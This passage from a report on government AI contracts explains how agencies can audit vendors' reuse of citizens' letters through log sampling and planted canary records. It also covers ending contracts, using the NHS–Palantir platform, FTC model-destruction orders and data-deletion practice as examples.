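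Fingerprints also help to find copies, but only exact ones. Training an adapter for a few more steps changes its fingerprint but leaves almost all of the information in it intact, so the auditor should also search for files of the right type and size. To check backups, the auditor can choose a letter that the vendor should have deleted, ask the vendor to restore a backup made after the deletion date, and search the backup for that letter.

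Reuse that leaves no copied file is most likely to happen through staff who work on both the agency's system and the vendor's commercial product. Working on both is not a breach unless the contract forbids it. The auditor can list these staff, check what they changed in the commercial product in the weeks after they saw the agency's data, and ask them to explain any changes that resemble the agency's work. Small vendors will have many such people, so interviews will take up more of the audit.

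To identify subcontractors, the auditor should start from the vendor's payments, because a transcription firm that the vendor forgot to list will still have sent an invoice. Subcontracts also have to include the right to inspect, or the auditor will be able to inspect only the main contractor.

### How many log entries to read

A six-month project might produce 200,000 access events, each showing that a person or program opened a file. The auditor can't investigate them all by hand, so they draw a random sample and find out which task required each access and whether the person had approval.

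If 0.5% of the events are improper, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance that all 600 are proper is 0.995^600, or about 0.049.

If the auditor finds no abuse in the sample, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. But 0.5% of 200,000 events is 1,000, so nearly 1,000 cases of abuse could still have gone undetected. Finding rarer abuse takes a much larger sample.

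| Share of events that are improper | Improper events in 200,000 | Chance that a sample of 600 finds one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 99.8% | About 300 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 95% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 45% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 6% | About 28,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every improper event in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them because of vague entries such as "maintenance", the 95% falls to 78%. The sample must also be drawn at random from the whole log, because an auditor who reads 600 consecutive events from a quiet week learns only about that week.

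Random sampling works well for detecting frequent, careless misuse, such as engineers browsing letters out of curiosity. It can easily miss a single large theft, because someone who copies the entire archive at once may leave only a handful of logged events. The auditor should therefore also check every event in a few high-risk categories, including bulk downloads, use of removable drives, new accounts and access by people who had left the project.

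### Planted records

An auditor can borrow the test that checkers run before a model leaves a secure environment, which looks for false records planted in the training file. Auditors often call these records canaries. The score, known as exposure, depends on how high the model's probabilities rank the planted reference number:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

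If a nine-digit number ranks first among the billion possible ones, the exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. A rank of 1,000 gives about 20 bits, which is still strong evidence of memorisation, and a rank of 500 million gives 1 bit. To save computing, the auditor can score a random million candidates instead of all billion. A number that was not in the training data would rank above all of them only about one time in a million.

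Running this test on the agency's own model measures how much of the letters that model has retained. An auditor looking for vendor reuse should run it on the vendor's other products. If a number that exists only in the agency's training file has high exposure in the vendor's commercial model, the vendor almost certainly trained that model on the file or on text derived from it.

The agency should write the canaries itself and keep the list secret, because a vendor that knows them can filter them out. It can also put different numbers in the copies it gives to different firms, so that if a number surfaces later, the agency can tell whose copy it came from. Some canaries can work without a model. If an invented claimant has an email address that the agency monitors, a marketing message to that address shows that somebody has used the file. The invented claimants must stay out of the live benefits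 system, and the planted letters should be a tiny share of the file so that they don't affect the model's accuracy.

To calculate exposure, the auditor has to read the model's probabilities. This is easy for an open-weight model in the agency's own environment, but it may be impossible for the commercial products where reuse would show up, because many services return only text, or probabilities for just a few likely next words. The auditor can still give the model the opening of the planted letter many times and watch for the number, but this is far less sensitive. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the letter with the right number. That is 100,000 times more likely than a random guess, and calculating exposure would almost certainly reveal it, but an auditor who prompts the model 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the number.

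A contract can avoid some of these problems by requiring the vendor to run the auditor's test on its own machines and hand over only the ranks. The auditor then has to check that the vendor loaded the right model, for example by comparing its answers to test questions with the public product's answers.

A positive result is strong evidence that the vendor trained on the planted letters, but a negative one proves little. There may have been too few letters to leave a trace in a model trained on billions of pages, or the vendor may have removed reference numbers before training. A vendor that trained only on the officials' labels or on usage data would also pass the test.

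### What vendors object to

Vendors' first objection is that audits would expose their trade secrets. GSA accepted part of this argument in its June draft, which included an exemption for trade secrets, source code and model weights, according to Crowell & Moring. The usual answer is that an audit of data use needs little of this material. For example, a list of the people who opened a claimant's letter is not a trade secret. If the auditor must see something sensitive, such as the code that assembles training files, they can read it at the vendor's office under a confidentiality agreement and report only their conclusions to the agency. The model's probabilities are harder to share safely, because a competitor could use enough of them to imitate the model, so vendors have a fair case for running the canary test themselves while the auditor watches.

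The second objection is that the vendor's systems also contain other customers' data, which the vendor has promised to protect. This is often true, and the agency would want its own data protected from other customers' auditors. Vendors usually offer to extract the agency's entries from a shared log, but then the vendor decides what the auditor sees. It's better to agree before the work starts that the agency's project will have its own logs and storage. If it's too late for that, the auditor can write the search, watch it run, and check a sample of the excluded entries with the other customers' names hidden.

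Large cloud companies may refuse individual inspections and instead offer a certificate or report from an independent firm. These reports are worth having because they cover physical security and staff vetting, which one customer could never test properly. But they typically assess controls across a whole service and rarely show whether anyone used this agency's letters to improve another product, so the agency still needs its own logs and the right to test.

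The third objection is cost. Checking a sample of 600 events at five minutes each takes about 50 hours, which is modest for a large contract but a serious burden for a small town or vendor. As a compromise, the buyer often pays for routine audits and the vendor pays if the auditor finds a material breach. Towns that use the same product can share an audit, as Dutch public bodies share assessments of office software. If the budget is small, the agency should spend it on checking the training runs and the copies, because a model that has learned from the letters is much harder to correct than a badly kept log.

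### Deciding in advance what a finding leads to

NHS Digital's auditors found many problems, but their strongest sanctions could harm patients. A benefits agency could face the same problem. GSA's right to suspend a model at any time is only useful if officials can sort the post without the model. Ending the contract can also be expensive, since even after termination for cause, GSA's final clause limits the contractor's share of decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order.

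A contract with smaller penalties is easier to enforce. The agency could agree on something like this with the vendor:

- If log entries have no recorded reason, the vendor explains them within five working days and the auditor doubles the sample.
- If the auditor finds a copy that is not on the list, the vendor deletes it, the auditor confirms the deletion and the vendor pays for the audit.
- If a training run is missing from the manifest, all training stops until the auditor has traced the weights, while the existing model keeps sorting letters.
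- If the agency's letters or labels turn up in another product, the agency withholds payment, informs the regulator, publishes the finding and may end the contract.

A finding should stay open until someone other than the vendor has checked the fix. If the vendor merges, changes its name or closes, the finding should pass to whichever organisation now holds the data. The agency should check who that organisation is before letting it log in.

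## Ending the contract: deletion, transfer and dependence

An audit can give an agency a reason to leave its vendor, and the contract will end eventually even if every audit is clean. When it ends, the vendor will still have citizens' letters in its backups, and perhaps an adapter trained on them, and the agency's officials will still need to sort incoming post. An agency that can't manage without its vendor can't credibly threaten to leave, which weakens its position in every dispute over reuse of the data.

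The NHS in England faced this problem in 2026 with Palantir, the American company that supplies its main data platform. The platform connects records and is not a fine-tuned model, but much of what the NHS has built works only on Palantir's product, just as an adapter works only with its base model.

### How the NHS came to rely on Palantir

In March 2020 Palantir offered the NHS its Foundry software for £1 to help plan the response to Covid, according to Digital Health's *Palantir's road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023). A contract worth an estimated £1 million followed in July. By June 2023 NHS England was choosing a supplier for a permanent system, and it gave Palantir one more year and almost £25 million for a "smooth transition and exit service" from Foundry, as UKAuthority's *NHS England awards new contract to Palantir* reported. That November a consortium led by Palantir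 won the permanent contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, and the NHS stayed on Foundry.

The Federated Data Platform sits on top of hospitals' existing systems and gives staff a combined view of the data in them, for example to match patients with free operating theatres. Each hospital trust or regional health board has its own version and is the controller of the data in it. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers from what they send to it.

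NHS England's contract with Palantir for the Federated Data Platform committed it to only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then twice by one year. Under the *FDP Services Agreement* (NHS England, 2023), the contract expires unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants an extension. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that people often call the option to stop in March 2027 the break clause, but NHS England doesn't have to act to stop then. If officials had done nothing by December 2026, the contract would have ended, and NHS England would have owed only unpaid charges and payments for certain assets. It can also end the contract at any other time without giving a reason, but then it owes Palantir a termination payment.

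A contract that ends unless the buyer extends it favours the buyer, because the vendor has to earn each extension. This helps only if the buyer has a workable alternative.

### What Palantir may do with the records

Palantir's contract with NHS England has one of the strictest published bans on reuse. Palantir may use NHS data only to perform the contract. It may not keep statistics or analysis derived from the data, or base any product on "any information, learning or insight derived from it". This wording seems to forbid Palantir from taking even a general lesson to its next customer if the lesson came from the data, a question that GSA's clause left unsettled. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives training an AI model as an example of what Palantir cannot do.

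Data about how NHS staff use the platform is an exception, and Palantir may collect it under its Platform Use Terms. Palantir can change those terms on three months' notice without NHS England's consent, as long as the change does not materially shift liability or risk. NHS England then has six weeks to object. If the two sides can't settle the objection within another three weeks, NHS England can end the contract at once and pay nothing. This is a strong right, but NHS England can use it only if its staff read the notices and object in time.

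Another clause lets both sides keep using techniques, ideas and know-how they gained during the work. It is an exception only to the duty of confidentiality, so the ban on reuse should still apply. But Palantir's lawyers could argue about where an engineer's know-how ends and "learning" from patient data begins.

The contract lets Palantir's staff access data in the platform "in the course of Service provision", including identifiable records when the work requires it. They may not try to identify patients in de-identified data unless the NHS asks them to. NHS England states that Palantir's staff and contractors outside the UK cannot access personal data on the platform. It is unclear how many of Palantir's UK staff have opened identifiable records, or why. The access logs should contain the answer, and NHS England could publish a yearly count.

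NHS England redacted some of the terms that matter most to outsiders, including the limit on what Palantir would owe for losing NHS data or breaking data protection law. Without that figure, the public cannot judge how much the company has at stake. NHS England published the schedules as a separate part of the *FDP Services Agreement*, and their entire description of Palantir's technical solution is blank.

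### What the NHS would keep

| Item | Owner | What the NHS can do after Palantir leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records and other NHS data | The NHS | Keep using them, while Palantir must stop |
| The shared data model and other material made for the contract | NHS England | Keep using it, including any Palantir know-how inside it |
| Software that Palantir wrote specially for the NHS | Palantir | Use and modify it free of charge, permanently |
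| Foundry | Palantir | Nothing, once the contract and any period of termination assistance are over |

In its explainer, NHS England says it owns the intellectual property in material it commissions. Under the contract, however, Palantir keeps the intellectual property in specially written software. The NHS gets a permanent licence, but software written for Foundry might not run anywhere else.

If NHS England asks, Palantir must also license its software to a replacement supplier without charge. But the contract lists "None" under "Supplier Software" and lists Foundry separately, as a cloud subscription that lasts for the term. This right may therefore not allow a replacement supplier to run Foundry.

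NHS England makes a reasonable case that the lock-in is limited. Hospitals' own systems remain the primary record, so a hospital would not lose its patients' notes if the platform shut down. Staff can export data at any time, NHS engineers maintain many of the national tools, and other companies can offer applications for the platform. But the NHS would lose the connections between systems, the tools built on them and the routines that staff have learned.

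The contract also requires an exit plan, which Palantir writes and updates. A supplier has little reason to make replacing it look easy, so a buyer should at least have someone else test the plan.

### Separating the objections

Campaigners, doctors and MPs have opposed the contract for years, but they do not all object to the same thing.

*Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports the campaign group Foxglove's argument that companies like Palantir "can't be trusted with our health data". This objection seems to rest more on distrust of Palantir than on any known case of it reusing patients' data. The contract bans such reuse, but only inspecting Palantir's systems could show whether the ban works.

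Others worry about dependence on Palantir, which would be a problem even if the company handled the data perfectly. *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commons science and technology committee called Palantir's growing role in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wants the government to build and buy credible domestic alternatives. A second parliamentary committee has called for the contract to end.

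The remaining objections are to Palantir and the people behind it. Hegarty cites the company's support for US immigration enforcement and for the Israeli military in Gaza, and a statement by its co-founder and chair, Peter Thiel, that he does not believe freedom and democracy are compatible. Clauses on data cannot resolve these objections. Palantir promised not to embarrass the NHS or damage public trust in it, but only through acts "in relation to this Agreement", which would not include its work for other governments. Officials warned that the company's reputation would affect how many trusts took up the software, according to Marsden (2026) in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*.

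Mixing these objections together leads to poor remedies. Moving the NHS to another company's platform that was just as hard to leave would satisfy people who object to Thiel but do almost nothing about dependence. Moving to open standards while keeping Palantir as one of several suppliers would reduce dependence but do almost nothing to satisfy those people.

### Why 2027 was too late

The government confirmed in June 2026 that it was reviewing the contract, which had been running for more than two years and had nine months left in its first term. On 16 June Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England official responsible for the platform, told MPs that the review would cover "how we exit and how can we exit", DHInsights reported.

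By November the review had concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive" and that the NHS could not practically replace the software within four months, according to the Financial Times. On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run to March 2029. The government said the extension was necessary for continuity of care, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start a new procurement in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. The new tender will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology, though foreign companies can bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

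Palantir had argued that ending the contract would put "politics above patients". It welcomed the extension as good news for patients and said it would invest more in the UK.

If a tender takes 18 months, the dates work out as follows.

| Tender starts | Tender ends | Contract expires | Time left to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | March 2027 | March 2027 | None |
| June 2026, when the review was under way | December 2027 | March 2027 | Nine months late |
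| July 2027, the earliest date now planned | January 2029 | March 2029 | About two months |
| December 2027, the latest date now planned | June 2029 | March 2029 | Three months late |

To leave in March 2027 with a few months for the switch, NHS England would have had to start replacing Palantir in mid-2025. It could have started as late as mid-2026 if Palantir had kept the service running for most of a year after the contract expired. The contract provides for this termination assistance, and a group of doctors' and patients' organisations argued for using it. *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their claim that the NHS could safely wind down the deal in 2027. Without a tender under way, though, the assistance would have run out with no replacement other than the NHS's older tools. By November 2026 ministers were probably right that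 they couldn't leave in four months, but their own departments had let the earlier dates pass.

The NHS could have stopped using the platform sooner at some hospitals than at others. NHS England had listed 137 trusts as benefiting from it, then deleted the list after 29 of them told campaigners that they were not using all or most of the system. Leaving would cause little disruption at trusts that barely use the platform, but more at those that schedule operations on it.

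The new dates, like the old ones, leave too little time to change vendors. Even if the tender starts in July 2027, the winner will have about two months to connect well over a hundred hospitals. The 2023 contract allowed a year just to move from one Foundry system to another. The contract still includes two optional one-year extensions, which could keep Palantir in place until March 2031. The government will probably need at least one extension unless it starts the tender earlier or runs it faster.

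Doctors' Association UK, which published *Palantir* (2026), has signed a joint statement calling for an exit plan now, before the NHS chooses a new supplier. This is good advice whoever wins, because bidders need to know which data, tools and connections they would take over, and officials could use the plan to write the tender. Imperial College's independent £700,000 evaluation of the platform, which began in 2026, will not help much with this because its final report is due in 2029, when the tender should be over.

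According to Hegarty, Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs in an email that the company would use the two years to better position itself for future contracts.

### When the vendor changes hands

A vendor can also stop working with the agency because it sells the business, moves it to a parent company or runs out of money. The patients' or claimants' records are then held by an organisation that nobody consulted them about.

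Streams, the kidney-alert app at the centre of the Royal Free ruling, moved from DeepMind to Google. DeepMind already belonged to Google when it began working with hospitals, but it ran its health work separately and promised never to link patient records to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google itself. It also wound up the independent panel it had appointed to review its health work. The hospitals' contracts were with DeepMind, so each trust had to agree to the move. Most had done so by September 2019, though Yeovil's trust reportedly did not. In 2021 Google decided to close Streams.

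The hospitals had some power at that point because their consent was needed, so a trust could refuse or ask for better terms. But a trust whose doctors rely on an app is reluctant to refuse, and patients had no say. The promise to keep the data apart from Google's products offered protection only where a contract repeated it.

Sensyne Health shows what can happen when a vendor fails. NHS trusts gave the company anonymised patient records in return for shares and a portion of future income, and Sensyne analysed the records for drug companies. It joined the London stock market in 2018, but by early 2022 it was close to running out of cash. Investors rescued it on terms that left existing shareholders with very little. The company left the stock market, and the business continued as Arcturis Data.

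The trusts accepted shares because they seemed a fair return for their data. But the shares gave them a financial interest in the company's use of the records, which conflicted with their job of policing that use. The shares also lost their value when the company collapsed, just when the trusts most needed to know who would control the data next. A licence to use the results, or a labelled copy of the database like the one Moorfields Eye Hospital received, would have survived the collapse.

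Under the Palantir contract, the company cannot transfer its rights or duties without NHS England's written consent. If another company buys Palantir, Palantir only has to notify NHS England within a month. The contract also requires a plan to keep the service running if Palantir becomes insolvent. An agency adapting a model should go further and have the right to its records, labels and weights as soon as the vendor shows signs of financial trouble. An administrator who takes over a failed company works for its creditors and may try to sell a fine-tuned model.

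### Getting the work back in a usable form

When a contract ends, a vendor can return every record and still keep the analysis that officials spent years producing with its software. In 2017 the New York Police Department was replacing Palantir's software with its own system. BuzzFeed News reported that the department wanted the analysis its officers had produced with the software, such as links between people, places and cases. Palantir supplied a file, but the police said it was not in a standard format that their new system could read. The company declined to provide a way to translate it, saying that this would expose its intellectual property. It is unclear how the dispute ended.

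The police had a point because their officers had made the links and they had paid for the tool, but so did Palantir, which had designed the way the software stored them. The contract should have specified an export format before anyone created the first link.

The NHS contract is better on this point. Palantir must supply NHS data on request "in the format reasonably specified by the Authority", and the definition of NHS data includes data that Palantir must generate under the contract. But this right is not on the list of clauses that continue after the contract ends. NHS England should therefore request all of this data, and open it in another system, before the contract ends.

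A benefits agency's equivalent of the officers' links is the labels its staff attached to letters and their corrections of the model's mistakes. A spreadsheet containing each letter's reference number, the model's answer and the official's answer would be enough. Without the corrections, a new supplier has to wait for its own model to make the same mistakes.

### What deletion means for each kind of copy

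The Palantir contract has two sets of deletion terms, one weaker than the other. Palantir must delete or return personal data, including copies, if the controller directs it to in writing. For NHS data in general, it must make sure, "so far as reasonably practicable", that electronic copies cease to be "readily accessible" from its computers. Palantir could arguably meet this term while keeping the data in an archive that takes an engineer a day to restore. De-identified data that no longer counts as personal would get only this weaker protection.

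The stronger term also depends on a letter from each of potentially more than 200 controllers. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* assures patients that local bodies "like (insert trust/ICB name)" are in full control of their versions. The trust did not replace the placeholder with its own name, so it may well need reminding to send the letter. Amazon hosts the platform as Palantir's sub-processor, according to NHS England's *Part 2* (2025), so the instruction has to reach Amazon's copies too.

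For an agency that has fine-tuned a model, the copies differ in how completely anyone can delete them.

| What the vendor holds | What deletion can achieve | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and labels in live storage | Complete removal, if the list of copies is right | Search every system on the list, and some that are not |
| Logs | Removal of letter text, while the vendor keeps the record of who opened what | Read a sample |
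| Backups | Removal as each backup expires | Try to restore letters after the last expiry date |
| The adapter and the copies saved during training | Complete removal of the files | Search by file type and size |
| A vendor's own model, if it trained on the letters | Removal only by destroying the model or returning to an earlier version | Test for planted records |

Logs can contain claimants' words, but they are also the evidence of any misuse. The vendor should not delete anything until it has given the agency a full copy of the logs and the auditor has finished with them.

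If a vendor certifies deletion on the same day it deletes the live data, the certificate is usually untrue because backups still hold copies. Suppose a vendor keeps each nightly backup for 90 days and deletes citizens' letters from its live system on 31 March. The 30 March backup will still contain them until it expires on 28 June. If the vendor restores that backup in May to repair a fault, the letters return to the live system, possibly without anyone noticing. The vendor should therefore keep a list of deleted files and delete them again after any restoration.

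An agency that holds the encryption key can make the data unreadable faster by destroying the key. This works at once on every copy encrypted under that key, including backups, but not on copies that somebody has already decrypted. The agency needs a separate key for the project, or it will lose access to its other files.

Deleting an adapter removes what it learned, as long as the vendor finds every copy. Removing one claimant's letter from an adapter that the agency wants to keep is harder. The reliable method is still to train a new adapter without the letter. Machine unlearning methods try to reduce the influence of chosen records without starting again, but proving that they worked is difficult, and further training can bring back what they suppressed. An agency that expects deletion requests could collect them and retrain every few months.

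If a vendor has trained its own large commercial model on the letters, retraining it without them could cost many millions of pounds. The contract should require the vendor to keep versions saved before it trained on the letters, so that it can go back to one and lose only the later training.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts but had kept them, and it had used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The FTC ordered the company to delete the photos, the facial measurements taken from them, and any models or algorithms it had developed with them.

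The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose diet app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 it used the remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters and wrongly flagged customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images and anything developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

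These orders take away the benefit of the misuse. A company that deletes the data but keeps its model has lost little, since it wanted the data to build the model. Rite Aid's case is especially relevant to agencies because the order also covered images passed to other firms.

The FTC's orders offer limited protection for citizens' records. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it might not be able to act against a vendor that used an agency's letters in ways that a badly written contract allowed. The companies agreed to these orders in settlements, so it is unclear how a court would rule if a vendor fought one. It is also hard to check that a company has destroyed every copy of a file that can be as small as 14 MB. The FTC relies heavily on sworn statements for this.

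An agency can borrow the remedy by adding a contract term that requires the vendor to destroy any model, adapter or other weights it trained, even partly, on the agency's records without permission. Vendors will resist this for their flagship products, because one engineer's mistake could force them to destroy a model that earns most of their income. A fair compromise is to let the vendor go back to a version from before the mistake, provided it withdraws the affected version from sale and pays for the auditor to confirm both steps.

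### Orders that forbid deletion

A court can stop a vendor from deleting data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

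The order covered ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans, the Team plan for small groups, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or API customers with such an agreement. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

For more than four months, OpenAI had to keep copies of conversations that users had deleted. The affected customers had done nothing wrong and were not parties to the lawsuit. If a council's staff had drafted letters on an ordinary paid plan, the preserved data would have included claimants' details. A council with zero retention would have left OpenAI nothing to preserve, so zero retention protects data from court preservation orders as well as from the vendor's own staff.

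Deletion clauses almost always make an exception for data the law requires the vendor to keep, as the Palantir contract does, and an agency can't remove that exception. It can require the vendor to report a preservation order at once, unless the court forbids that, and to ask the court to exclude the agency's data. It can also require the vendor to keep any remaining data in separate storage that product teams cannot open, and to delete it within a fixed time after the order ends.

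### An exit schedule

Suppose the benefits agency signs a three-year contract for a model that sorts its letters. If a tender takes 18 months, as the NHS expects, and the handover takes six, the agency has to decide 24 months before the contract ends whether to look for a new supplier. By then it will have one year's experience of the vendor. It can give itself more time by making the first term longer, keeping the right to leave early, or agreeing at the start to hold a new tender whatever happens.

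| When | Hand over | Delete | Certify and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before real letters arrive | Exit plan, export formats and a list of every system that will hold data | Nothing yet | Agency staff open an export of invented letters in another system |
| Every six months | Labels, officials' corrections, test letters, adapter, settings and an updated list of copies | Old adapters and copies saved during training | A team without the vendor's help runs the model for a day |
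| 24 months before the end | Documents that bidders will need | Data the agency no longer needs | The agency decides whether to leave, and starts the tender |
| Six months before the end | Everything above, to the new supplier | Nothing, in case the handover fails | Old and new systems sort the same letters and officials compare the results |
| Last day | Final logs and any remaining corrections | Staff accounts | The agency confirms in writing that it can sort a full day's post alone |
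| Within 30 days | Nothing | Live letters, labels, indexes and weights, including subcontractors' copies; then the agency destroys its key | A named director signs a certificate that lists each system, date and method |
| After the last backup expires | Nothing | Backups | The auditor tries to restore a planted letter, and the agency releases the final payment |
| A year later | Nothing | Any model that fails the test | The auditor looks for planted records in the vendor's new products |

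With a closed model the vendor has no working adapter to hand over, so the labels and corrections matter more.

*Call-Off Schedule 10 (Exit Management)*, the Government Commercial Agency's standard terms for ending UK government contracts, lets a buyer demand help beyond the exit plan by sending a termination assistance notice. When it signs the contract, an agency should settle how long that help lasts and what it will cost, since a vendor that has just lost the contract has no reason to offer a discount. Six months would suit the letter-sorting model, and the agency can end the help early if the new system works.

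The vendor will usually want to delete everything soon after the contract ends, because stored letters are a liability. The agency should not approve deletion until the new system has sorted real post for at least a few weeks. During that time, the old vendor keeps the data in locked storage and may use it only to restore the service.
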